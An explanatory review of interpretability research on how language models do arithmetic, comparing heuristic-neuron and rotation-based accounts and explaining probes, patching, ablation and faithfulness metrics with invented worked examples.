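# Major and minor mechanisms in language model predictions: do simple heuristics outweigh mathematical algorithms?

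## What makes a mechanism major or minor

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until those probabilities fit a large body of writing, but nobody specifies how the network should compute them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure by examining and altering the model's internal activity. They look for mechanisms, which are sets of model parts that together turn some information in the input into an effect on the output. On a stated set of inputs, a mechanism is major if it accounts for a large share of the output and minor if it accounts for little, even if it works perfectly well.

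The difference has caused the most trouble in explanations of addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) explains arithmetic in four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) by a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make plausible answers somewhat more likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) explains addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B by rotation, in which the model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by adding angles. Both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B is a close relative of Llama3-8B.

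Each side leaves room for the other's account. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic number features exist but call them only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that rotation "could be one method of an ensemble". In the accompanying blog post, also titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni considers it likely that models use several algorithms coupled together. More recently, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristic rules, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) isolates 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to periodic features. The open question is mostly how much of the answer each mechanism supplies.

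### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, symbols or numbers. In Llama3-8B, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. The transformer then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

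Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from the token "226" to the final "=", where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the vector it receives and outputs its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

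Attention heads and MLPs add their output to what is already there; they do not replace it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a simple recursion:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The final stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logit of any candidate answer is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with one term for each attention head,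 one for each MLP, and one for the original token vector.

Transformers complicate this sum by rescaling the stream as they go, a step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues treat the rescaling as a fixed factor for any given input, so it changes the weight of each term but the logit is still the sum of the terms. The decomposition also counts only each part's direct contribution to the answer. A head that copies "226" to the last position may add nothing to the logit of 158 and still be indispensable, because later neurons depend on what it copied.

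### Heuristics, algorithms and memorised answers

A model could get 226 − 68 right because it had memorised that problem and its answer, which would help with no other problem. At the opposite extreme, an algorithm is a single procedure that covers every input in its range and passes through meaningful intermediate values, such as the carried digits in column addition. Rotation would also count as an algorithm, with angles as the intermediate values.

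A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and favours a set of plausible answers. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds strongly to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of about thirty wrong answers. If a second, hypothetical rule favoured numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts. Enough further rules could single out 158, even though none of the rules computes the difference.

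The lines between algorithms, heuristics and memorisation are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues place their own finding "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorisation, and describe the heuristics as memorised rules. A large enough bag of heuristics could also cover every problem in a range, as an algorithm would, and differ only in combining many separate votes instead of following one chain of steps.

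Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is using an algorithm or rules of thumb, because an algorithm that runs on noisy internal values will also produce wrong answers. GPT-J, the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark traced rotation most closely, solves only 80.5% of additions of two numbers below 100. Llama3.1-8B solves 98.0% of them, but they found weaker evidence of rotation in it.

Finding an algorithm in a model does not establish that the model relies on it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that form during training and run in parallel with little central control. On this view, a principled circuit can do exactly what its discoverers claim and still influence a prediction less than many shallower heuristics do together.

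### Presence, use and share

The claim that a model "adds with circles" may mean that the model represents numbers on circles, that it uses this representation to add, or that this use accounts for much of its output. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the next.

The usual evidence for presence is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the model represents the information, but not that later computation uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction among its principles for the field. Experiments with amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises, support it. Researchers remove the information that a probe has found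 and measure how the model's behaviour changes. How well the probe performed need not correlate with how much the task depended on the information.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the positions that represent the objects flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions with high accuracy, but replacing the activity no longer affected the prediction. These are vision models, so the result does not transfer directly to arithmetic in text, but it does show that probe accuracy alone cannot establish whether a model uses the information at a given position.

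To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the running model and see whether the output changes. Work can be called "mechanistic" whether or not anyone has done this. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense of the word, which requires a causal claim, from a broad sense, which covers any description of a model's internals. In the broad sense, a circular pattern in the model's activity counts as a mechanistic finding. Both addition papers meet the narrow definition, since both report the measured effects of intervening on the model.

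An intervention can show that part of a model matters without showing what that part does, so Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. If silencing a neuron makes the model worse at additions with results between 150 and 180, the neuron matters for those additions, but it could be applying a rule for that range or contributing to a different computation that happens to be active there.

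Showing that a model uses a mechanism does not establish how much that mechanism contributes to its predictions. An effect of a tenth of a logit can be real and repeatable across thousands of prompts, yet almost never change an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a standing limitation of the field in which an analysis can capture a genuine causal pathway without identifying the others, making it hard to tell whether that pathway is sufficient or only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) observed that most earlier work had aimed to show that single mechanisms exist, and asked instead which one becomes dominant in the final prediction.

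### A toy example

Ortu and colleagues compare two candidate answers and measure how much each block of the model adds to one answer's logit, minus how much it adds to the other's. The same method works for addition if the candidates are the correct answer and its strongest rival. The lead is the correct answer's logit minus the rival's, so the model ranks the correct answer first when the lead is positive.

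Suppose a model's parts fall neatly into rules, rotation and everything else, and contribute to the lead on two prompts as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Contribution to the lead | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | +4.0 | +0.2 |
| Rotation | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| **Lead** | **+3.5** | **+0.3** |
| Lead without rotation | +3.0 | −0.2 |

The softmax makes the ratio between two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the difference of their logits. On prompt 1, the correct answer's logit leads by 3.5, so the answer is about 33 times as probable as the runner-up. Removing rotation lowers the ratio to about 20, and the correct answer is still the most probable. On prompt 2, the lead is only 0.3, so the ratio is 1.35. Removing rotation lowers it to 0.82, which makes the wrong number more probable than the correct one.

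Rotation contributes exactly the same amount in both cases. What differs is how close the contest is without it.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 prompts, 95 like the first and 5 like the second, the average lead is 3.34, of which rotation supplies 0.5, or about 15%. Without rotation, the model loses 5 correct answers. Without the rules, it loses 95, because the lead on prompt 1 drops to −0.5, while the lead on prompt 2 drops to 0.1 and the answer stays correct. The rules are therefore major on this set and rotation is minor. A researcher who tested only prompts of the second kind would correctly find the reverse for those prompts, since removing rotation would make every answer wrong and removing the rules would leave every answer correct.

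The choice of measure matters as much. Rotation is equally important on both prompts if we measure its effect on the lead, but it matters only on prompt 2 if we measure whether the answer changes. Percentages of the lead can also exceed 100%, because some contributions are negative. On prompt 2, rotation contributes 0.5 to a lead of 0.3, which is 167% of the lead but 71% of the positive contributions, and both figures are correct.

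Whether a mechanism is major depends on the inputs and the measure, so a claim that it is major is incomplete without both. A mechanism that is minor on average can still determine the prediction in individual cases where all other effects nearly cancel out.

The two addition papers use different inputs. Nikankin and colleagues use all four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrate on adding numbers from 0 to 99. To locate the important parts, both teams run patching experiments only on prompts the model answers correctly. This is a sensible way to cut noise, but it leaves out cases in which a mechanism pushed the model to a wrong answer, so the resulting rankings measure how much each part supports correct answers.

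Real models are more complicated than the table in at least two ways. Removing one part can change what the others do. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly compensated after researchers disabled attention heads. In the table, rules and rotation also occupy separate parts, but in a real model a single neuron might belong to both descriptions.

### One token at a time

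All of this concerns how a model computes a single next token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits (the subsets of components that carry out a task) explain how a model generates one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to summarise. The addition papers stay within this limit by using problems whose answers the model can produce as one token.

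A model that writes out its working makes a long series of predictions rather than one, and each token it writes becomes input for the next prediction. It could follow the column method on the page, carrying digits, while using heuristics to predict each digit. So even if heuristics dominate within one prediction, we can infer little from that about whether the written reasoning follows an algorithm.

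The way a model splits up numbers also matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which gives each digit its own token, must need additional algorithms to combine them. They also suspect that models of different sizes may learn different ways of adding.

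## How a mechanism's contribution is measured

Researchers need different tools to test whether a mechanism is present, whether the model uses it, and whether its contribution is major. Probes and the logit lens read the model's internal activity, patching and ablation change it, and faithfulness scores estimate how much of the output a circuit accounts for.

### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe multiplies the activity at one layer and position by a separately trained matrix to make a prediction. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position of Llama3-8B, with one output for each of 1,000 candidate answers. The probes recovered the answer accurately only at the final position, starting about halfway up the model's 32 layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* repeats this test on the same model with bare sums, word problems and Python code. In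 all three formats, probe accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29, at 92% to 97%. Both teams used the probes to choose which layers to search, then intervened on neurons in those layers.

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights and later layers respond only to what their weights are sensitive to. If the last digit of a sum lies along a direction that no later weight matrix picks up, a probe will find the digit, but it won't affect the model's output. Information can also appear too late to be used. The next prediction depends only on the final position's residual stream after the last layer, so information that a probe reads from other positions at that point can no longer affect it.

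A probe can also do part of the computation itself. Suppose the stream has one direction whose value grows with the first operand and another whose value grows with the second, but the model has not yet added the operands. A linear probe can add the two values, and its output will then track the size of the sum.

The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies a vector from inside the model by the model's output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to get a logit for every token. Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the fixed vectors that individual neurons write, to see which numbers' logits each neuron's vector raises most. They then multiplied those logits by the strength of the neuron's response to each prompt, to estimate how much the neuron adds to the correct answer. This comes closer to measuring a contribution, but it covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Many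 neurons that respond to a single operand write vectors that do not correspond to any answer and seem to supply features for later layers, so the logit lens assigns them only a small contribution.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on an altered prompt, and a run in which researchers swap one component's activity between the two. Researchers test whether the component is necessary by putting its corrupt activity into the clean run, and whether it is sufficient by restoring its clean activity in the corrupt run.

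Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" and overwrote one MLP's output with its output on "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, that MLP was carrying something that distinguishes the two prompts. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already proposed a way to score such changes, which Nikankin and colleagues adopted:

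effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

The original answer is r, the answer to the other prompt is r′, and P and P\* are probabilities before and after the patch. Both terms are relative changes, so a change in a tiny probability can dominate the result. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.0001 to 0.001 and lowers that of 158 from 0.900 to 0.899, the effect is about 4.5, although the model's output has barely changed. This seems to have had little influence on the findings in practice. Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with log probabilities, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the same components ranked highest when they used logits.

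Exact patching needs a fresh run for every part on every prompt, and GPT-J has 458,752 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* uses this estimate to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer and then patches those exactly. But the estimate can be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two refined versions of attribution patching on six tasks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23% (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit), while the circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

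Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers have to choose what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review the options. Zero ablation is the simplest, but the component may never take the value zero in normal use, in which case later layers receive abnormal input. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts. Resample ablation uses its value on some other prompt, which is the same as activation patching.

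Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever stays the same across prompts. A component's average output over thousands of arithmetic prompts still indicates that a number comes next. Mean ablation therefore measures how a component helps to choose between numbers, while zero ablation also measures how it helps make the answer a number.

Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation of that connection destroys information the program needs, but resampling it changes nothing. The two methods therefore disagree about whether the connection matters, even though researchers know exactly how the model works.

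Mean ablation and patching from other inputs are both alternatives to zero ablation, and neither is clearly better than the other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores easier to get but yielded less complete circuits than mean ablation. It also repeats the known objections that mean ablation can push a model into unusual states and unpredictably affect its measured performance.

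Removing any large set of components damages a model, so a fall in accuracy needs a control. Li and Subramani subtracted the damage from removing a random set of the same size and composition. They also tested whether a circuit matters to one task in particular by removing circuits that belong to other tasks. When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, one of their methods gave circuits whose removal lowered accuracy on their own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When the units were single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. So a component can be major for addition because the model needs it for everything. But removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

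### Direct and indirect effects

An ordinary patch measures a total effect, because every later layer receives the new value and some change their output in response. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. To isolate an attention head's direct effect, researchers let only the final logit calculation receive the altered output and hold every later layer at its original activity. The rest of the total effect is indirect, because it passes through later components.

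Suppose patching the head that copies "226" to the last position cuts the correct answer's lead by 2.0 logits in total, but by only 0.1 through the head's direct path to the output. If the indirect effect is defined as the remainder, it is 1.9 logits. Patching the indirect paths separately might give a different figure, because neurons respond nonlinearly and the effect of one change can depend on another. Dividing these interactions among components requires another rule, such as Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a component over every order in which the components can be added.

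Researchers can patch a whole component, a single connection between two components, or a complete path from input to output. Patching complete paths is the most precise option, but Miller and colleagues note that it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each of GPT-J's 28 layers, a signal can go through the attention block, the MLP or neither, which gives 3²⁸ paths, or about 23 trillion, even at a single position.

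Stolfo and colleagues call their score an "indirect effect", a term from causal mediation analysis. In that framework, the change of prompt is the cause, the component is a mediator, and the indirect effect is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the component, by any route from there to the output. The term can be confusing because researchers who use path patching would call the same quantity the component's total effect.

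### Tracing arithmetic through GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues used these methods in 2023 to find where models do arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the experiments on Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The prompts were questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", preceded by two solved examples. For each operation and each of six wordings, they drew 50 pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers. They copied the output of one MLP or attention block, at one token position, from the run on the first question into the run on the second.

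The first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two operands. At the last position, attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs mattered most around layer 20. This suggests that early layers encode the numbers, attention carries them to the end of the question, and late MLPs compute the answer there.

However, the late MLPs might have had a large effect only because they still carried the operands. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also used pairs of questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the upper-half MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, when the results differed, but only 4.4% when they matched. In the other three models, this share fell from 33–44% to 5–8%. The profile of the attention effects hardly changed, peaking at layer 13 in both cases. This is good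 evidence that attention carries the operands and the late MLPs produce information about the result.

The late MLPs were also far less important in other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. Within layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons for sums written in digits were also among the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap was under a quarter with number retrieval and about the level expected by chance with factual questions.

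A further experiment links the late MLPs in Pythia-2.8B to the model's ability to solve three-operand problems. Their share on these problems was 13.5% before extra training on them. After the training, the model solved about 40% of the problems and the share had risen to 24.7%.

The study locates the computation in the MLPs of layers 19 and 20 but doesn't determine its form. Patching a whole MLP would give much the same result whether it implemented a bag of rules or a rotation.

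### The faithfulness formula

Patching components one at a time gives a ranking. Faithfulness gives a score for a whole circuit: researchers leave the circuit running, ablate everything else, and compare the result with the intact model. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

The normalised logit (NL) is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value when everything outside the circuit c is mean-ablated, NL(∅) is its value when everything is mean-ablated, and NL(M) is its value in the full model. NL(M) is always 1 because the full model answers all the test prompts correctly.

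A circuit can have an F close to 1, which suggests a nearly complete explanation, and still get the prompt wrong. Suppose NL(∅) = 0.60 and NL(c) = 0.98. Then F = 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95, but an NL below 1 means that another token has a higher logit than the correct answer. If the highest logit is 20, the correct answer's logit is 19.6, and the wrong token is about 1.5 times as probable.

When NL(M) is 1, the formula simplifies to

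F(c) = 1 − (1 − NL(c)) / (1 − NL(∅))

This score is the share of the fully ablated model's shortfall that the circuit makes up. The same circuit therefore scores higher when the fully ablated model performs worse. If NL(∅) were 0.90 instead of 0.60, the circuit would score 0.80.

The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average, with 0.97 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues treat the normalised logit as a proxy for accuracy and conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. Since the normalised logit cannot exceed 1, an average below 1 shows that the circuit got some prompts wrong, but not how many, so 0.96 does not mean that it answered 96% of them correctly. The circuit keeps every MLP and leaves out only attention heads, so this score cannot be used to decide between rules and rotation.

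*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* uses the same formula, but its comparison is less even. The baseline ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, while the circuit run leaves attention and the early MLPs untouched. If those parts alone raised NL from 0.60 to 0.80, a circuit with no late neurons would score 0.5. The study's comparison with random sets of neurons is therefore more informative than the absolute score. The selected neurons did consistently better than the random ones.

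A circuit can be faithful even if the intact model hardly depends on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with completeness, which applies the same formula after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because nothing useful remains without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar measure, "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. Faithfulness can be high and kill low if other components compensate for the loss. The paper also combines scores across circuit sizes and gives more weight to small circuits, so a method cannot score well just by including most of the model.

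### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence are alternatives to the normalised logit. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer still ranks first. Logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen alternative. KL divergence compares the full probability distributions by summing p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. It is positive whenever the distribution changes, whether the change helped or hurt the correct answer, and zero otherwise.

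Suppose a model has only three candidate answers to 226 − 68. In this invented example, one rule adds 5 to the logits of numbers ending in 8, and another adds 3 to the logits of numbers in the 150s.

| | Intact model | Without last-digit rule | Without range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of 158, 168, 157 | 20, 16, 16 | 15, 11, 16 | 17, 16, 13 |
| Model's answer | 158 | 157 | 158 |
| Logit of 158 minus 168 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
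| Logit of 158 minus 157 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Normalised logit | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| KL divergence from intact | 0 | 1.19 | 0.24 |

Which rule appears to contribute more depends on the metric. The last-digit rule is decisive for accuracy, while the range rule contributes nothing to it. The range rule supplies three quarters of the logit lead over 168, and the last-digit rule supplies none because it raises both candidates equally. If the lead is measured over 157 instead, the last-digit rule contributes more than the range rule. Both rules affect KL divergence, but the last-digit rule's effect is about five times as large. The normalised logit falls by only 0.06 when the answer changes from right to wrong.

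A logit difference is particularly easy to misread because it does not detect a mechanism that raises the logits of the correct answer and the chosen alternative by the same amount.

### How far scores depend on the method

Miller and colleagues tested how much faithfulness scores depend on the method of measurement, using a well-known circuit in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, "Mary". The original evaluation found that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, but other reasonable methods gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%. Scores rose when connections were ablated instead of whole components. They fell when resampling replaced mean ablation, and when ablation was applied at every position instead of only those the circuit specified.

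The score even depended on whether the leads were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives a score of 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, where a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

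More recent work found that the choice of what to keep can matter even more. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, while others keep only the connections that the discovery method selected. The circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate under the first approach.

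The type of ablation does not always matter this much. Li and Subramani repeated their removal experiments with mean instead of zero ablation, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every example sum is one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. Removing certain attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers used zero ablation, mean ablation or replacement values specific to each prompt.

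The difference probably lies in how much of the model the researchers replace. When they remove a small circuit, the rest of the model still runs as usual. In a faithfulness test, they keep the circuit and replace most of the model with substitute values, so the choice of substitute can affect the result far more. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron-level test, for example, replaces the activations of about 98.5% of the MLP neurons in the middle and late layers with their means.

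## Arithmetic by many simple rules

The patching experiments of 2023 showed that GPT-J computes arithmetic results in its late MLPs, but not how. Nikankin and colleagues examined the individual neurons in those MLPs in a paper released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They concluded that the models they studied do arithmetic using a few thousand neurons that act as simple rules, rather than a general procedure.

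Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, tested on problems with operands from 0 to 300. Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J gave similar results, although the last two solve few of these problems. GPT-J gets 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions right, and Pythia-6.9B gets 30% and 4%. The main experiments use only problems that the model solves, so in Pythia the rules account for only the 4% of subtractions it gets right.

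### From 226 − 68 to 158

The first MLP processes each token separately and adds numerical detail to it. In Llama3-8B, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226. Another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. A third fires for numbers near 17 or 170, a pattern that makes more sense for strings of digits than for quantities.

Three attention heads, in layers 2, 15 and 16, then copy the operator, the second operand and the first operand to the "=" position. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier movement of information into the positions these heads copy from, the circuit performed as well as before. Each head therefore delivers information about a single token, and the circuit has not yet combined 226 with 68. Addition, subtraction and division need only six heads in total, while multiplication needs 20.

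The MLPs from layer 16 onwards combine the operands. The neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 is in one of these MLPs, at layer 24. It boosts 158 only slightly, so the answer also depends on neurons that respond to other features of the problem.

The neuron in layer 24 is what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic, because its activity depends on both operands and its output vector raises the logits of matching answers. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, such as whether the first is even, and often seems to supply features for later layers instead. Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of rules as an "unordered" bag, but if some rules supply the input to others, the computation has at least two stages.

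The circuit stayed highly faithful when the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total. The four operations rely on partly different neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons important to either of two operations were important to both.

### How neurons were matched to rules

Nikankin and colleagues mapped each important neuron's activity, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. They looked for recurring shapes by eye and used them to define five types of rule.

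| Type of rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | In subtraction, raises the logit of 0 |
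| Several results | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. For the rule that the result is from 150 to 180, it would list all the subtractions that fit, of which there are 4,216 with operands from 0 to 300. It would then use the logit lens to rank all subtractions by how strongly the neuron contributes to the correct answer, and take the top 4,216. If the two lists share at least 60% of their problems, here 2,530, the neuron counts as implementing the rule. For indirect heuristics, the algorithm ranks problems by the neuron's activity alone. One neuron can match several rules.

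By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by inspecting matches and balancing false positives against misses. This threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. The range from 150 to 180 covers about 9% of all subtractions with a non-negative result, so a neuron that ranked problems at random would score about 0.09. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a random neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, and a slight preference for even first operands would be enough to pass.

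The list of rules is also long. The remainder type alone includes 83 rules for each operand and 83 for the result. To judge the 91% figure, it would help to know how many unimportant neurons also match a rule.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their types are also limited to patterns people can recognise. The remaining 9% of neurons affect the answers too, but their maps show no clear pattern. These neurons might implement rules nobody has thought of, or work in some way that doesn't involve rules.

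### Removing the rules

If the rules produce the answers, removing one should lower accuracy on the problems it applies to and have little effect on the rest. For each rule, the researchers took 100 solved problems that fit it and 100 that did not, then zeroed all the neurons matched to the rule. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

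The model still solved about two thirds of the problems that a missing rule applied to. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons fail to fire on many of the problems their rule covers. Each problem also draws on several rules, so the remaining rules can be enough to solve it.

A second experiment therefore removed several rules at once. For each problem, the researchers used the operands and the correct result to identify which rules applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not apply. Removing the applicable rules did far more damage in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

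This control is weaker than it looks. Setting a neuron to zero changes little if the neuron was hardly active, and the matching procedure selects neurons that are most active on the problems their rule covers. The experiment does show that the labels predict which neurons a given problem depends on, which a meaningless classification could not do. But any computation whose parts are each active on only some problems would probably give a similar result.

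The researchers also examined why Llama3-8B fails on some problems, comparing 50 it solved with 50 it did not. The failed problems had more neurons with matching rules on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the failures. The other possible explanation was that the rules worked badly, either because neurons failed to fire when they should have or because they boosted the correct answer too little. Consistent with this, the rule neurons contributed slightly more in total to the correct answer on solved problems.

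The difference is small, and the measurement leaves out how much the same rules raised the wrong answer's score. Measuring their contribution to the correct answer's lead over the wrong one would have been a more direct test.

### The rules during training

To test whether the bag of rules developed late in training and replaced an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues analysed saved copies of Pythia-6.9B. They began with the earliest copy that performed well at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, and then examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps.

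The neurons that implement rules in the finished model took on those roles gradually during training. Other neurons implemented rules at earlier checkpoints but later stopped. On average across checkpoints, the neurons that kept their roles to the end supplied 79% of the rules' total contribution.

The researchers then repeated the removal experiment at every checkpoint, on 50 solved problems per operation. Removing 25 applicable rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time, while removing random important neurons did much less damage. If an earlier, independent mechanism could have solved these problems, the model should have kept solving some of them. The experiment found no sign of such a mechanism from step 23,000 on, but it can't rule one out in the first sixth of training, when the model could hardly do arithmetic.

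### Does the evidence exclude an algorithm?

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues call it "unlikely" that another, algorithm-based mechanism exists. The removal experiments support this only for an algorithm that runs on neurons the researchers did not remove and that can produce the answer by itself. The experiments would not have detected a separate mechanism that contributes to the answer but can't produce it alone. They also would not have detected an algorithm that runs on the removed neurons, since it would have failed along with the rules.

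Many of the rules refer to the result, so some neurons may be reading an answer that earlier layers have already worked out and converting it into logits. A neuron that fires for differences between 150 and 180 needs some information about the difference, but it could also get this by combining the operands itself. That neuron is in layer 24, and probes can begin to read the answer several layers earlier.

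*Arithmetic in the Wild* uses a trained method to find a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that can be swapped between prompts with predictable effects. Before the MLP in layer 18, the two inputs of a problem could be swapped separately. After it, this no longer worked cleanly, but swapping the sum succeeded close to 100% of the time. Moving the corresponding activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt often made the model answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month), or sometimes 114.

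A sum that later layers use is a meaningful intermediate value, and a model that only combined independent votes for the answer would not need one. However, the swaps do not show how layer 18 computes the sum. Many small rules could produce an intermediate sum, just as they could produce a final answer.

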